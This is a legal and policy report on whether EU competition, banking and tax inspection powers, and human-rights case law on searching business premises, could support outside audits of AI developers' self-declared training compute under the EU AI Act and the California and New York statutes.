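# Unannounced on-site inspections in competition, banking and tax law as precedents for auditing AI training compute

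## Training compute and what an inspector would check

In an unannounced on-site inspection, public officials visit a company's premises without warning to examine and copy its records and question its staff. Competition authorities use these visits, known as dawn raids, to look for cartels. Bank supervisors and tax authorities have related powers of entry, which they use with or without notice. These powers have begun to matter for artificial intelligence because several laws now place duties on companies that build AI models according to how much computation went into the model, and the companies do the counting themselves. A compute audit is an outside check of that count. Whether the older inspection powers would help with such an audit depends first on what there is to check.

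### Training compute and the legal thresholds

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. The developer (the company that trains the model, or "provider" in EU law) runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Doing this for trillions of tokens takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of these operations. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of such operations it performs per second.

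Legislators chose training compute partly because a developer knows roughly how much a run will take before anyone can test the finished model. Compute has also tracked ability fairly well. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring AI chips, treats it as a proven indicator of what models can do. Compute also leaves physical traces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that large training runs need large clusters of chips, which outsiders can detect and measure, and that few companies own enough chips.

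Better training methods can produce the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, quotes the European Commission's description of compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

The main threshold in the EU AI Act is 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose AI model, meaning one able to perform a wide range of tasks, is presumed to carry "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds this threshold, and its developer then takes on extra duties of risk assessment and security. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether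 a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission may change the 10^25 threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still lists 10^25.

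California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model is covered if its training exceeds that total, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training on narrower material, or by trial and reward). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and counting rule, and starts on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both states reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual gross revenues above $500 million. New York first defined those developers by their spending on compute but dropped that test in the 2026 amendment, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*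 (2026). Revenue is much easier to check than training compute, since companies already keep accounts that outsiders audit. California's legislature seems to have recognized the difficulty of checking compute, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, when reviewing the definitions each year, whether parties other than the developer can verify them.

### Two ways to calculate it

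The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) include an annex on estimating training compute. Developers may use any sufficiently accurate method, and the annex describes two.

One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backward to find the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission (2025) illustrates the formula with a model of 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter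 to process every token. Many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those P has to be the number of active parameters, or the result will be several times too high.

The other calculation starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image model whose documentation reports 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that makes about 10^23 FLOP.

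The two formulas can be used to check each other only if their inputs come from different sources. Engineers often calculate utilisation (U) by dividing 6 × P × D by the computation the chips could have done at peak. If a developer puts this value of U into the hardware formula, the result will be the same as the first formula's, including any mistakes. U therefore has to come from measurements on the chips.

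The value of H, the chip's peak speed, also needs care. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that reaching 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If the Commission's peak speed for the H100, 989 trillion FLOP/s, is used instead, the same run comes to nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Peak speed varies with the version of the chip and the number format, and an H100's peak is about twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision, so an inspector who did not know which format a run used could be wrong by a factor of two.

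### What the Commission counts

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run and later fine-tuning. It also includes generating synthetic data (training text that another model wrote), unless the data are publicly accessible. Compute spent on discarded output counts too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If a developer merges several models into one, the total must include the compute that went into each.

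The list of things a developer may leave out is longer than one might expect:

- testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- exploratory research that improved the model only through what the staff learnt from it
- failed experiments in generating synthetic data, where the developer threw the results away
- the training of a "parent" model from which the developer distilled a smaller one
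- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- repeated calculation of intermediate results to save memory.

The last item complicates the hardware method because a chip's counters include repeated calculations in their totals. An accurate reading from the chips can therefore exceed the figure the developer has to report.

The Commission uses a narrower count for the 10^23 mark, limited to compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The definitions in the California and New York statutes lack this detail. They include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but do not mention synthetic data. One model could therefore have two or three equally defensible totals.

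The Commission accepts a reported compute figure if, in the developer's "best judgement", the actual amount is within 30% of it. Under this standard, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the EU threshold. Because the standard depends on the developer's judgement, showing that a figure was 40% too low would not by itself show that the developer fell short of it. An inspector would also have to find out what its staff believed when they made the estimate. The Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, so an inspector should be able to ask for that record.

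### The evidence a training run leaves

Much of the evidence is held by the host, the company that runs the data centre or cloud service on which the developer trains the model.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The owner of the machines, often the host; chip sellers have matching sales records | Number and type of chips (N and H) |
| Scheduler log, the cluster's record of which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long | Whoever manages the cluster: the host, or a developer that rents whole machines | Chips and time for each job (N and L) |
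| Power readings | The host; the electricity supplier has totals for the site | Whether the chips were busy or idle |
| Invoices | Both host and developer | Chip-hours paid for |
| Training logs, with settings, speed and tokens processed | The developer | Tokens (D) and utilisation (U) |
| Saved model weights, copies of the parameters from different stages of the run | The developer, sometimes on the host's storage | Parameters (P), and whether the run went as described |

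Heim and colleagues examined what hosts already collect, using privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. Hosts record which hardware a customer rents and for how long, because they bill for it, and customers would find those records very hard or impossible to alter. Hosts also monitor power and network traffic to keep their clusters healthy, and some record how busy each chip is. They generally cannot see the customer's code or data, so their records are good evidence of a job's size but not of its purpose.

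Billing data alone can settle some cases. Multiplying chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives the maximum compute a run on those machines could have used. If that maximum is below 10^25 operations for everything a developer rented, and the developer had no other chips, none of its training runs can have reached that threshold. Power readings are a rougher guide because consumption does not rise in proportion to the work done. Annex XIII of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, still allows the Commission to use estimated cost, training time and energy use as indications of compute when deciding whether to designate a model as a systemic risk.

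The host's records are valuable because they are independent of the developer, but some of the largest developers run their own data centres. In those cases there is no invoice, or only an internal transfer, and one company holds nearly every record in the table. The only outside sources are the chip seller's file and the electricity meter.

Saved weights could in principle offer a stronger test. Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and that developers should keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector could then rerun parts of the training to check whether the transcript leads to the snapshot. The design had open technical problems, and Shavit acknowledged that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Ordinary saved weights,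 which developers keep so that they can resume after a crash, come with no such guarantee, but an inspector could still ask about a gap in the sequence or a date that does not fit.

### Four ways a claim can be wrong

A developer can report the wrong compute figure by mistake. Someone may guess the utilisation, use the peak speed of the wrong chip, or make the estimate before training ends and never revise it. In these cases the developer has no reason to hide the calculation, and an auditor who has it and the training logs can usually find the error.

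A developer and an authority may accept the same list of jobs but disagree about whether a particular batch of experiments was exploratory research or contributed to the model. This is a disagreement about law. The Commission's guidelines give its interpretation of the Act, but the EU courts have the final say. To assess such a dispute, an auditor needs a breakdown of compute by job, with enough detail to show each job's purpose.

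An omitted run is harder to find. The developer declares the main run correctly but leaves out another that should have counted, such as a long stretch of reinforcement learning. The records of the declared run may look normal. An auditor can find the omission by adding up all the jobs in the scheduler log, or all the chip-hours on the invoices, and asking what the unexplained remainder was. This requires records for the whole cluster over the whole period, which is far more intrusive than requesting those of the declared run.

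Even complete records from a declared cluster can't show whether a developer also did training work at an undeclared site. Heim and colleagues describe a developer that trains a model in stages with several hosts, or through several accounts, so that no single host sees a reportable total. They compare this to splitting a bank transaction to avoid a reporting threshold. Inspectors would need leads from outside the declared site, such as chip sales, payments to unfamiliar suppliers, transfers of very large files, or an employee who talks. Shavit made supply-chain monitoring one of the three parts of the proposal because a developer with unlisted chips could pass every inspection of the listed ones.

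### Four ways authorities get facts

A request for information is a written demand for documents or answers, made without entering the premises. The authority sets out what it wants and by when, and the company searches its own files. A request takes few resources, and officials can send one to a host as easily as to a developer if the law covers both. Its weakness is that the authority sees only what the company found and chose to send, though the law may penalise a false or incomplete answer. The AI Act gives the Commission this power over developers of general-purpose models, along with a power to evaluate the models themselves. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

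In an unannounced inspection, officials search the premises themselves. They normally carry an inspection decision, which formally orders the inspection and states its subject and purpose. In some legal systems, a court must approve the visit first. The authority already suspects something and fears that a warning would give the company time to destroy or rearrange the evidence. Surprise protects existing records from deletion, but it can't supply records the company never kept.

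Standing examinations are part of a supervisor's continuing oversight of a company, and banking is the main example. Examiners can visit without suspecting wrongdoing, because the company is under supervision. They may announce the visit weeks ahead and stay for months. Over several visits they learn how the company's systems work and which figures should agree, which officials on a single raid have to learn in a few days. This requires the supervisor to keep a permanent staff and the company to give examiners repeated access to its records.

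Police or prosecutors carry out a criminal search when they suspect an offence, in most systems with a warrant from a judge. They can force entry and seize originals or whole devices, where an administrative inspector might only take copies. They also need more evidence to begin than an inspector would, and suspects have stronger protections, including the right to silence. They can search only if the suspected conduct is a crime, so a wrong compute figure would not be enough without something like fraud or deliberate falsification.

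## Grounds for an inspection and its scope

In EU competition law, the Commission may order an unannounced inspection only if it already has evidence of a possible infringement and writes down what it suspects. This rule suits the investigation of cartels, which tend to leave evidence such as complaints, confessions and odd prices, but it is less suited to checking compute declarations, because a false declaration can look just like a true one.

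### The inspection decision

The Commission's powers come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003). Under Article 20(4), a company must submit to an inspection if the Commission has ordered it by decision. The decision has to specify:

- the subject matter and purpose of the inspection
- the date on which it begins
- the penalties for failing to cooperate
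- the company's right to challenge the decision in the EU courts.

The Commission must consult the national competition authority before adopting an inspection decision. Officials give the company a certified copy of the decision when they arrive. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2021), revised in March 2024, nobody can require the officials to justify the decision or expand on its subject matter. The company's lawyers therefore have to work out the limits of the search from the decision's text.

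Article 20(3) provides for a weaker kind of visit, in which officials carry only a written authorisation. The authorisation also states a subject and purpose, but the company may turn the officials away, because the Commission can fine a refusal only when a decision ordered the inspection. If the company lets them in, the Commission can fine it for producing incomplete records or giving misleading answers.

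A simple authorisation would be enough for some compute audits, since a developer that has miscalculated its utilisation has little reason to refuse a visit and may welcome the help. But a developer that left out a training run could refuse, and would then know that the authority was interested.

### How much evidence is enough

The EU courts ask whether the Commission had "sufficiently serious indicia", meaning evidence that justifies a suspicion without proving it. The General Court, which hears these challenges first, restated the test in July 2025 in a case brought by the tyre maker Michelin. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarised the judgment in its case-law bulletin for that month.

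The Commission must have the evidence justifying an inspection when it adopts the inspection decision. The evidence may be open to several interpretations if the Commission's is plausible. Judges consider the items together because weak signs can reinforce each other. The Commission doesn't have to show that the matter is urgent or especially grave, or that a request for information would have failed. In Michelin's case it was enough that the Commission could not rule out the concealment or destruction of evidence.

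In its inspection decision, the Commission has to state as precisely as possible what it is looking for, but it doesn't have to disclose its evidence, define the market exactly, classify the infringement or give its dates. If the company later gives the court reasons to doubt the evidence, the judges examine it themselves. According to the law firm Steptoe, the General Court went further in October 2025, in a case brought by Red Bull. The judges made the Commission give Red Bull's lawyers a list of its evidence and a summary of the confidential parts, on condition that the lawyers kept both secret. The court found the evidence sufficient and ruled against Red Bull.

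Courts rule on these challenges after the inspection. Michelin partly won its case about 18 months after the Commission adopted the inspection decision, and a group of French supermarkets waited six years for a partial win.

### Decisions the courts have struck down

In January 2009 the Commission inspected the electric cable makers Nexans, of France, and Prysmian, of Italy, which it suspected of rigging bids, sharing out customers and exchanging sensitive information. Its decision ordering the Nexans inspection covered the supply of electric cables in general, "including, amongst others, high voltage underwater electric cables". In 2012 the General Court found that the Commission had reasonable grounds only for high-voltage underwater and underground cables, and annulled the parts of both inspection decisions that covered other cables. According to Jones Day's *European General Court Halts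 Dawn Raid "Fishing Expeditions"* (2012), no court had previously annulled any part of a Commission inspection decision.

Nexans appealed, arguing that the geographic scope was also too wide because the Commission had written only that the suspected agreements "probably have a global reach". In *Nexans and Nexans France v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument and accepted the phrase as sufficiently precise. It also held that inspectors could examine documents about projects outside Europe to investigate a suspicion about the European market, since cable makers who were dividing up customers worldwide might have left evidence in those documents.

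České dráhy, the Czech state railway, won a similar partial annulment. The Commission suspected it of charging fares below cost to drive out competitors, and in April 2016 ordered an inspection covering passenger rail in the Czech Republic generally. In 2018 the General Court found sufficient grounds to inspect for below-cost pricing on the Prague–Ostrava route, but annulled the decision for all other routes and conduct. The Court of Justice dismissed the railway's appeal in 2020.

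Michelin's case was about the period an inspection may cover. The Commission had started the investigation on its own initiative, without a complaint or a confession from a cartel member. According to the law firm Noerr, it used AI to screen hundreds of thousands of public statements and earnings calls, in which listed companies discuss their results with investors, and staff then reviewed the findings by hand. The Commission concluded that the large tyre makers might be using these statements to coordinate prices. In its inspection decision of 10 January 2024, it named a main period and added that there were signs of coordination in an earlier one.

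The General Court accepted the evidence for the main period but found too little for the earlier one. Steptoe explains that the Commission could not infer earlier coordination from the same statements. The court annulled the decision for the period before 16 January 2019, and the Commission cannot use evidence it seized about those years, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025). Crofts reported in September 2025, in *Michelin declines further EU court fight over tire-cartel raids*, that Michelin chose not to appeal.

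In February 2017 the Commission ordered inspections of several French supermarket groups, including Casino and Intermarché, which it suspected of exchanging information. Its main evidence came from interviews with their suppliers, which it had not recorded. The General Court accepted this because the Commission had not yet formally opened an investigation. The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that the Commission must record, in any form it chooses, any interview whose purpose is to collect information about the subject of an investigation, whether or not it has formally opened one (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 44/23*, 2023). Without the interviews, the remaining evidence was too weak to justify the inspections, so the Court annulled the decisions.

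The Commission then closed the whole case, seven years after it began. This account comes from *The Fundamental Importance Of Gathering Sufficient Evidence* (2025), a note by Mayer Brown, a law firm that had acted for one of the companies. The note also describes a case that the Commission won in April 2025 against Symrise, a fragrance maker. The Commission's evidence consisted largely of answers to requests for information and a report compiled from open sources. The General Court found this sufficient.

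### Why the courts bar fishing expeditions

Lawyers call an inspection without adequate grounds a fishing expedition, because officials are hoping to find something rather than checking a suspicion. The EU courts bar these inspections partly because companies, like individuals, have a right to protection against arbitrary intrusion by the state. Under EU law, the Commission doesn't need a judge's warrant for an ordinary inspection of business premises, and the General Court regards its later review of the inspection decision as compensation for the missing warrant. That review would mean little if the Commission could start an inspection without evidence, since the judges would have nothing to check the decision against.

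A company also learns from the scope how far it has to cooperate. Inspectors may search only for documents within the subject matter, a limit the German railway company Deutsche Bahn enforced against the Commission in 2015. If the subject matter were "any infringement of competition law", this limit would disappear. The company could not prepare a defence, and its staff would have no basis for objecting to a question.

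One argument for a looser rule is that cartels are secret and the people best placed to supply evidence usually belong to them. The courts have responded by keeping the standard of evidence low. For example, Michelin's public remarks to investors were enough to justify weeks of copying from its laptops and phones. But the Commission cannot extend a well-founded suspicion to products, routes or years for which it has no evidence.

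### Random checks and grounds for a compute inspection

Suppose 30 developers each declare training compute just under 10^25 FLOP, and every declaration is internally consistent. An auditor would like to choose three at random and check them thoroughly, because the chance of being chosen would discourage all 30 from cheating. Bank examiners can carry out random inspections like these, but an authority that had to meet the standard in Regulation 1/2003 could not. Under that standard, a developer that falsified its token count, chip-hours and utilisation consistently would avoid inspection until someone outside the company contradicted its declaration.

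Article 17 of the regulation lets the Commission inquire into a whole sector, and carry out inspections as part of the inquiry, when trade patterns, rigid prices or other circumstances suggest that competition may be restricted. The Commission opened its 2008 inquiry into the pharmaceutical industry with unannounced inspections. A similar power for compute might apply if the chips sold in a region could do far more training than all its developers together had declared. The authority would still need grounds for suspicion, but about the sector as a whole rather than one company. To allow random checks, a legislature would have to create a separate power and limit it in some other way, for example by fixing how the authority selects companies and which records it may see.

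Where an authority does need suspicion, it will have to build its grounds from sources that the developer doesn't control. The most obvious ground is a mismatch between declared compute and chip purchases. For example, a developer might declare 8 × 10^24 FLOP for its only large model, while a seller's records show that it received 5,000 H100 chips before training began. Running those chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, with the peak speed that the Commission uses, would come to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A discrepancy within the Commission's 30% margin would be poor grounds, but this estimate is nearly twice the declared figure.

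Even the larger gap shows only what the chips could have done. They may have been answering customers' queries, running experiments that the developer need not count, or waiting for a building to be finished. Under the Michelin test, a suspicion can stand even when there are other explanations, but surplus capacity alone is weak evidence. Most large developers own more chips than any one model needs, so if surplus capacity were enough, an authority could inspect nearly all large developers whenever it liked.

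Power use can strengthen the case for an inspection. If the site drew close to its full load day and night for three months while the developer had few customers, a long undeclared training run is a plausible explanation. The developer's public statements may also help, as the tyre makers' remarks on prices did. If an executive tells investors that a model took four months to train on 20,000 chips, the authority can compare those figures with the declaration.

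A whistleblower's account would probably be the best evidence, because an employee can name the missing run, the cluster and the dates. If the supermarket rule applied, officials would have to record the conversation from the first phone call on which they asked about the run. Where the law allows, an authority could also follow the approach in Symrise by first requesting information from chip sellers, electricity suppliers and hosts. However, a host may tell its customer about the request, and the inspection would then no longer be a surprise.

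### Wording the scope

If the evidence in this example held up, the central sentence of an inspection decision might read:

> Company X and all companies it controls must submit to an inspection concerning the suspicion that X under-reported the training compute of Model M by omitting training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or synthetic-data generation that it performed after 1 March 2026 on any computing cluster it owns or rents.

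The sentence names one model and one suspected breach, and its date should match the evidence. If the chips arrived on 1 March, they are not evidence of work done the year before, and a decision that also covered 2025 would risk partial annulment, as in Michelin's case. The sentence deliberately doesn't specify the clusters, because the authority suspects that a run is missing but can't yet know where it took place. The authority would still need some sign that X used machines beyond the declared site.

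A search of the scheduler log for an omitted run would include other models' jobs, and X would probably object that those were outside the inspection's scope. However, the 2014 Nexans judgment allowed inspectors to examine documents about projects elsewhere that might be relevant to the suspected infringement. By the same reasoning, officials could read the entry for an unrelated job to establish that it was unrelated. They could not then investigate whether X had also under-reported that other model.

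An inspection decision that was too broad might cover "X's compliance with its obligations under AI law in relation to its models". The authority has evidence only about Model M's compute, not about X's security, its risk assessments or its other models. A court following Nexans and České dráhy would annul the decision for everything except Model M's compute, and the authority could lose the right to use anything it had copied under the annulled part.

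A decision that was too narrow might cover "the pre-training of Model M at Site A between 1 March and 31 May 2026". It would survive almost any court challenge, but X has already declared that run. If the missing compute was used for reinforcement learning on rented machines in July, the inspectors would have no right to search for it. They would need a new decision, and X would have time to delete the logs before they returned.

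## Court authorisation and the right to respect for business premises

European human rights law does not require a judge to approve a search of business premises in advance, provided the law sets clear limits on the search and a court can review it fully afterwards. National law may be stricter. In France, for example, competition officials need a judge's order before a raid. The EU's highest court also set out an exception in July 2026 for phones and computers that employees use for both work and private life.

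Two courts developed these rules. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights, including all EU countries, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law, and its rulings bind the Commission.

### How Article 8 came to cover companies

Article 8 of the Convention protects everyone's private life, family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere only if the interference has a proper basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for one of the listed aims, such as preventing crime or protecting the country's economic well-being.

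The English text of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "home", while the French text uses the broader word "domicile". The European Court of Human Rights relied partly on this difference in Niemietz v. Germany (1992), a case about the search of a lawyer's office, when it held that Article 8 could cover professional premises. It added that states might have more freedom to interfere there than in a private house. In Société Colas Est v. France (2002), the court applied the right to companies themselves. It found a violation where French inspectors had entered the offices of road-building firms in 1985 and taken documents without a judge's permission.

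Article 8 can apply even when officials don't force their way in. In *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights considered tax inspections in which every company had let the officials in and handed over its papers. The court found that the inspections still interfered with the companies' home and correspondence, because the companies would have faced penalties for refusing. An inspector who made an AI developer hand over its scheduler log would therefore also need to satisfy Article 8.

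### Court review in place of a warrant

In *BRD* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights restated the test for unannounced competition inspections. A court's review after the inspection can make up for the lack of a prior warrant. The review must cover the facts and the law, for both the decision to inspect and the way officials carried out the inspection. If the inspection was irregular, the company must be able to obtain adequate redress.

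The Czech Republic failed this test in Delta Pekárny (2014). In November 2003 the Czech competition authority opened cartel proceedings against Delta Pekárny, a bakery company, and inspected its offices the same day. The officials served a notice with a general reference to the statute, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2014). Mondaq's *Dawn raids under Czech law violate right to respect for private life* reports that managers refused to open some folders on employees' computers, saying the folders were private, and that the authority fined the company about €11,500.

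The Czech courts reviewed the fine but not the facts that had led the authority to order the raid. No judge had considered, before or after the inspection, whether it was necessary or how long and extensive it should have been. The Strasbourg court found a violation by four votes to three and awarded €5,000. The Czech authority then stopped its dawn raids, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *No More Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic*.

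The Czech competition authority announced in March 2015 that it would resume dawn raids, although the law had not changed (Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Prohibition on Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic has Ended*). The Czech Supreme Administrative Court eventually upheld a fine of 52.8 million crowns on Delta and two other bakery companies and confirmed that the raids had been legal (Mondaq's *Czech courts definitively upheld fines for the bakery cartel*). The problem seems to have been how the courts reviewed raids, since the same statute remained usable once they reviewed them properly.

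BRD, a Romanian bank, lost a similar complaint. In October 2008 the country's competition authority suspected banks of colluding to raise the interest rate on loans to each other. Four inspectors arrived at BRD's headquarters one morning without a warrant, waited nearly three hours for the head of the legal department, and left that night with printed copies of 32 emails. The inspection order was vague, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the inspectors had explained its scope in person. They had also worked only with bank staff present and listed everything they opened. BRD could go to court immediately, and Romania's High Court examined the authority's file and whether the inspection was proportionate. The High Court ruled four and a half years after the visit, and the authority closed its investigation the following month without finding an infringement.

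In the same judgment, the Strasbourg court found a violation because the bank had no effective way to have a judge examine the seizure of two computers. Romanian prosecutors had taken them from the bank in a separate criminal case.

A warrant does not make up for poor review after the search. In *Vinci Construction et GTM Génie Civil et Services c. France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights considered a raid that a Paris judge had approved with 15 pages of reasons. The judge had examined the evidence of bid-rigging in hospital renovation contracts and limited the search to that business. In October 2007, officials copied many computer files and the entire work mailboxes of some employees, including confidential correspondence with lawyers.

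The Strasbourg court did not consider this copying indiscriminate, because the officials had tried to limit it to the subject of their investigation and had given the companies an inventory. But the companies could not see what the officials were taking or object to it during the raid, so they needed a judge to examine specific documents afterwards. The judge who heard their complaint recognised that lawyers' letters might be among the files, but checked only whether the officials had followed the formal rules. The court unanimously found a violation of Article 8. It also found a violation of Article 6, the right to a fair hearing, because the companies had no effective appeal against the judge's order.

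### Tax auditors and a shared server

The Strasbourg court gives tax authorities more discretion. Taxpayers calculate and declare their own income, and the court regards an audit as a complement to their duty to declare it accurately. Developers also calculate and declare their own training compute, so the tax cases are probably the closest precedents for a routine compute audit.

The leading case is *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld the copying of a whole server. The tax office in Bergen had told B.L.H., a holding company, that it would audit its accounts for 2001. More than a year later, in March 2004, auditors visited and asked to copy everything on the server B.L.H. used. B.L.H. gave them the passwords but refused to provide a full copy. It only rented space on the server from another company, and the server also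 held other firms' records and employees' private emails.

As a compromise, the two sides agreed that the tax office would keep a backup tape of 112,316 files sealed while the companies' complaint was pending. The Norwegian government did not dispute that only a small part of the tape was relevant to the audit.

Norway's courts treated the server as a "mixed archive". Because the companies had not kept their data clearly apart, the auditors were not limited to B.L.H.'s part and did not have to accept B.L.H.'s account of which files were relevant. Norway's Supreme Court accepted this reasoning by four votes to one, and the Strasbourg court found no violation by five votes to two.

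No judge had approved the demand, but the Strasbourg court found the other safeguards sufficient. B.L.H. had received a year's notice. Company representatives could attend when the auditors opened the tape, and the auditors had to write a report, return irrelevant documents and delete the copy when they finished. The court also regarded the measure as less serious than a criminal search, because a company that refused would face only administrative consequences, such as the tax office estimating its income.

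The two dissenting judges thought that the statute allowed auditors to review an archive but not to take a copy away. They considered the danger of abuse as great in a tax audit as in a criminal case. They added that the authorities had no grounds for suspecting the companies and did not have to give reasons for copying the server.

By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against Italy in Italgomme. Twelve companies and a sole trader had complained about inspections authorised by the local head of the tax authority or the revenue police. Some authorisations gave a reason, such as a low declared income or the lack of a recent audit. Four described the visit as the revenue police's own initiative to gather evidence for a tax assessment. Italy's highest court had held that authorisations for business premises needed no reasons, and that officials could take any document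 they considered relevant, even from years outside the audit.

The companies had little chance of challenging the inspections. They could go to the tax courts only if an inspection led to a tax demand, which might take years, and the government could not show that anyone in their position had ever succeeded in the civil courts. A taxpayers' ombudsman could only make recommendations. The European Court of Human Rights concluded that officials had "unfettered discretion", awarded each applicant €3,200 and told Italy to change its rules.

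In December 2025 the court found the same violation in another group of Italian cases, which Law and Pluralism's *Agrisud 2014 s.r.l. semplificata and Others. v. Italy* summarises. Italy had amended its law that year, but Rovagnati's *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU* (2025) argues that the amendment does not meet the court's requirements.

The Italgomme judgment does not rule out inspections without suspicion. The court was prepared to accept tax officials choosing companies by criteria such as size, type of business and estimated risk, if the criteria were binding. But it warned that, without public information about which premises officials had inspected over time, nobody could check whether they followed the criteria. This suggests how a law could allow the random checks that the competition rules prevent. The authority would publish its selection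 method, record each choice and explain to each developer how it was chosen.

### The EU courts on warrants

The Court of Justice first considered the question in Hoechst (1989), three years before Niemietz. Hoechst, a German chemical company, had turned Commission officials away because they had no warrant from a German court. The Court held that Article 8 protected people's homes but not business premises, but it recognised a general principle of EU law that protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. If a company resists, the Commission must ask the national authorities for help and follow their procedures, which may include getting a warrant.

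In Roquette Frères (2002), the Court of Justice accepted that protection of the home could extend to business premises in some circumstances, as the European Court of Human Rights had already held in Colas Est. It also held that when the Commission asks for help with an inspection, a national judge may check that the inspection decision is authentic and that the use of force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive. To do so, the judge may ask the Commission to explain what it suspects and why, how serious the infringement would be, and what part the company may have played.

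The national judge may not demand the evidence in the Commission's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU courts can rule on the lawfulness of the inspection decision. Regulation 1/2003 divides these roles in the same way, but it also requires the Commission to get a national judge's authorisation before searching a private home.

Deutsche Bahn argued that the Commission should need a warrant for business premises too. The Commission had inspected the company in March 2011 over its prices for traction electricity, which powers trains. Before the visit, the Commission had also told its inspectors of an unrelated complaint about a subsidiary that ran freight terminals. The inspectors came across documents about the terminals, and the Commission ordered a second inspection while they were still in the building. A third followed later that year.

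In 2015 the Court of Justice rejected the argument that the inspections required a prior court warrant, holding that full review by the EU courts afterwards was enough. According to a commentary in Eurojus, the judgment expressly mentions Delta Pekárny. The Court annulled the second and third inspection decisions, however, because the inspectors already knew what else to look for. Inspectors may open a new case only from documents they find by chance. Under the same rule, a compute authority with a tip about a second model would have to name that model in the inspection decision or keep the tip from its inspectors.

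A company can challenge the Commission's inspection decision, particular measures taken during the inspection (such as a refusal to treat a document as confidential), and the final decision in the case. It can also sue for damages. The General Court listed these remedies in the French supermarket case, and the European Court of Human Rights summarised the list in the BRD judgment. None of these actions automatically suspends the inspection, but the company can ask a judge for interim relief.

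### Seized emails and personal phones

Three Portuguese cases, the first being Imagens Médicas Integradas, reopened the question of court authorisation for electronic evidence. Portugal's competition authority had seized employees' emails while investigating the prices of remote radiology services and COVID-19 tests, and possible abuse of dominance in payment processing. A public prosecutor had authorised the seizures, and the companies argued that only a judge could do so. The Portuguese court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether work emails were protected correspondence, according to eucrim's *Case C-258/23*.

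The companies' argument had grown stronger in 2024, when the Court of Justice held in a criminal case, Landeck, that police generally needed approval from a court or independent body to access the data on a phone. The law firm VBB (2025) reports that the Court took the exceptional step of reopening the oral hearing in the Portuguese cases and convening a Grand Chamber, the larger panel it uses for important questions. Its Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion, advised that competition cases did not always require a court's prior approval.

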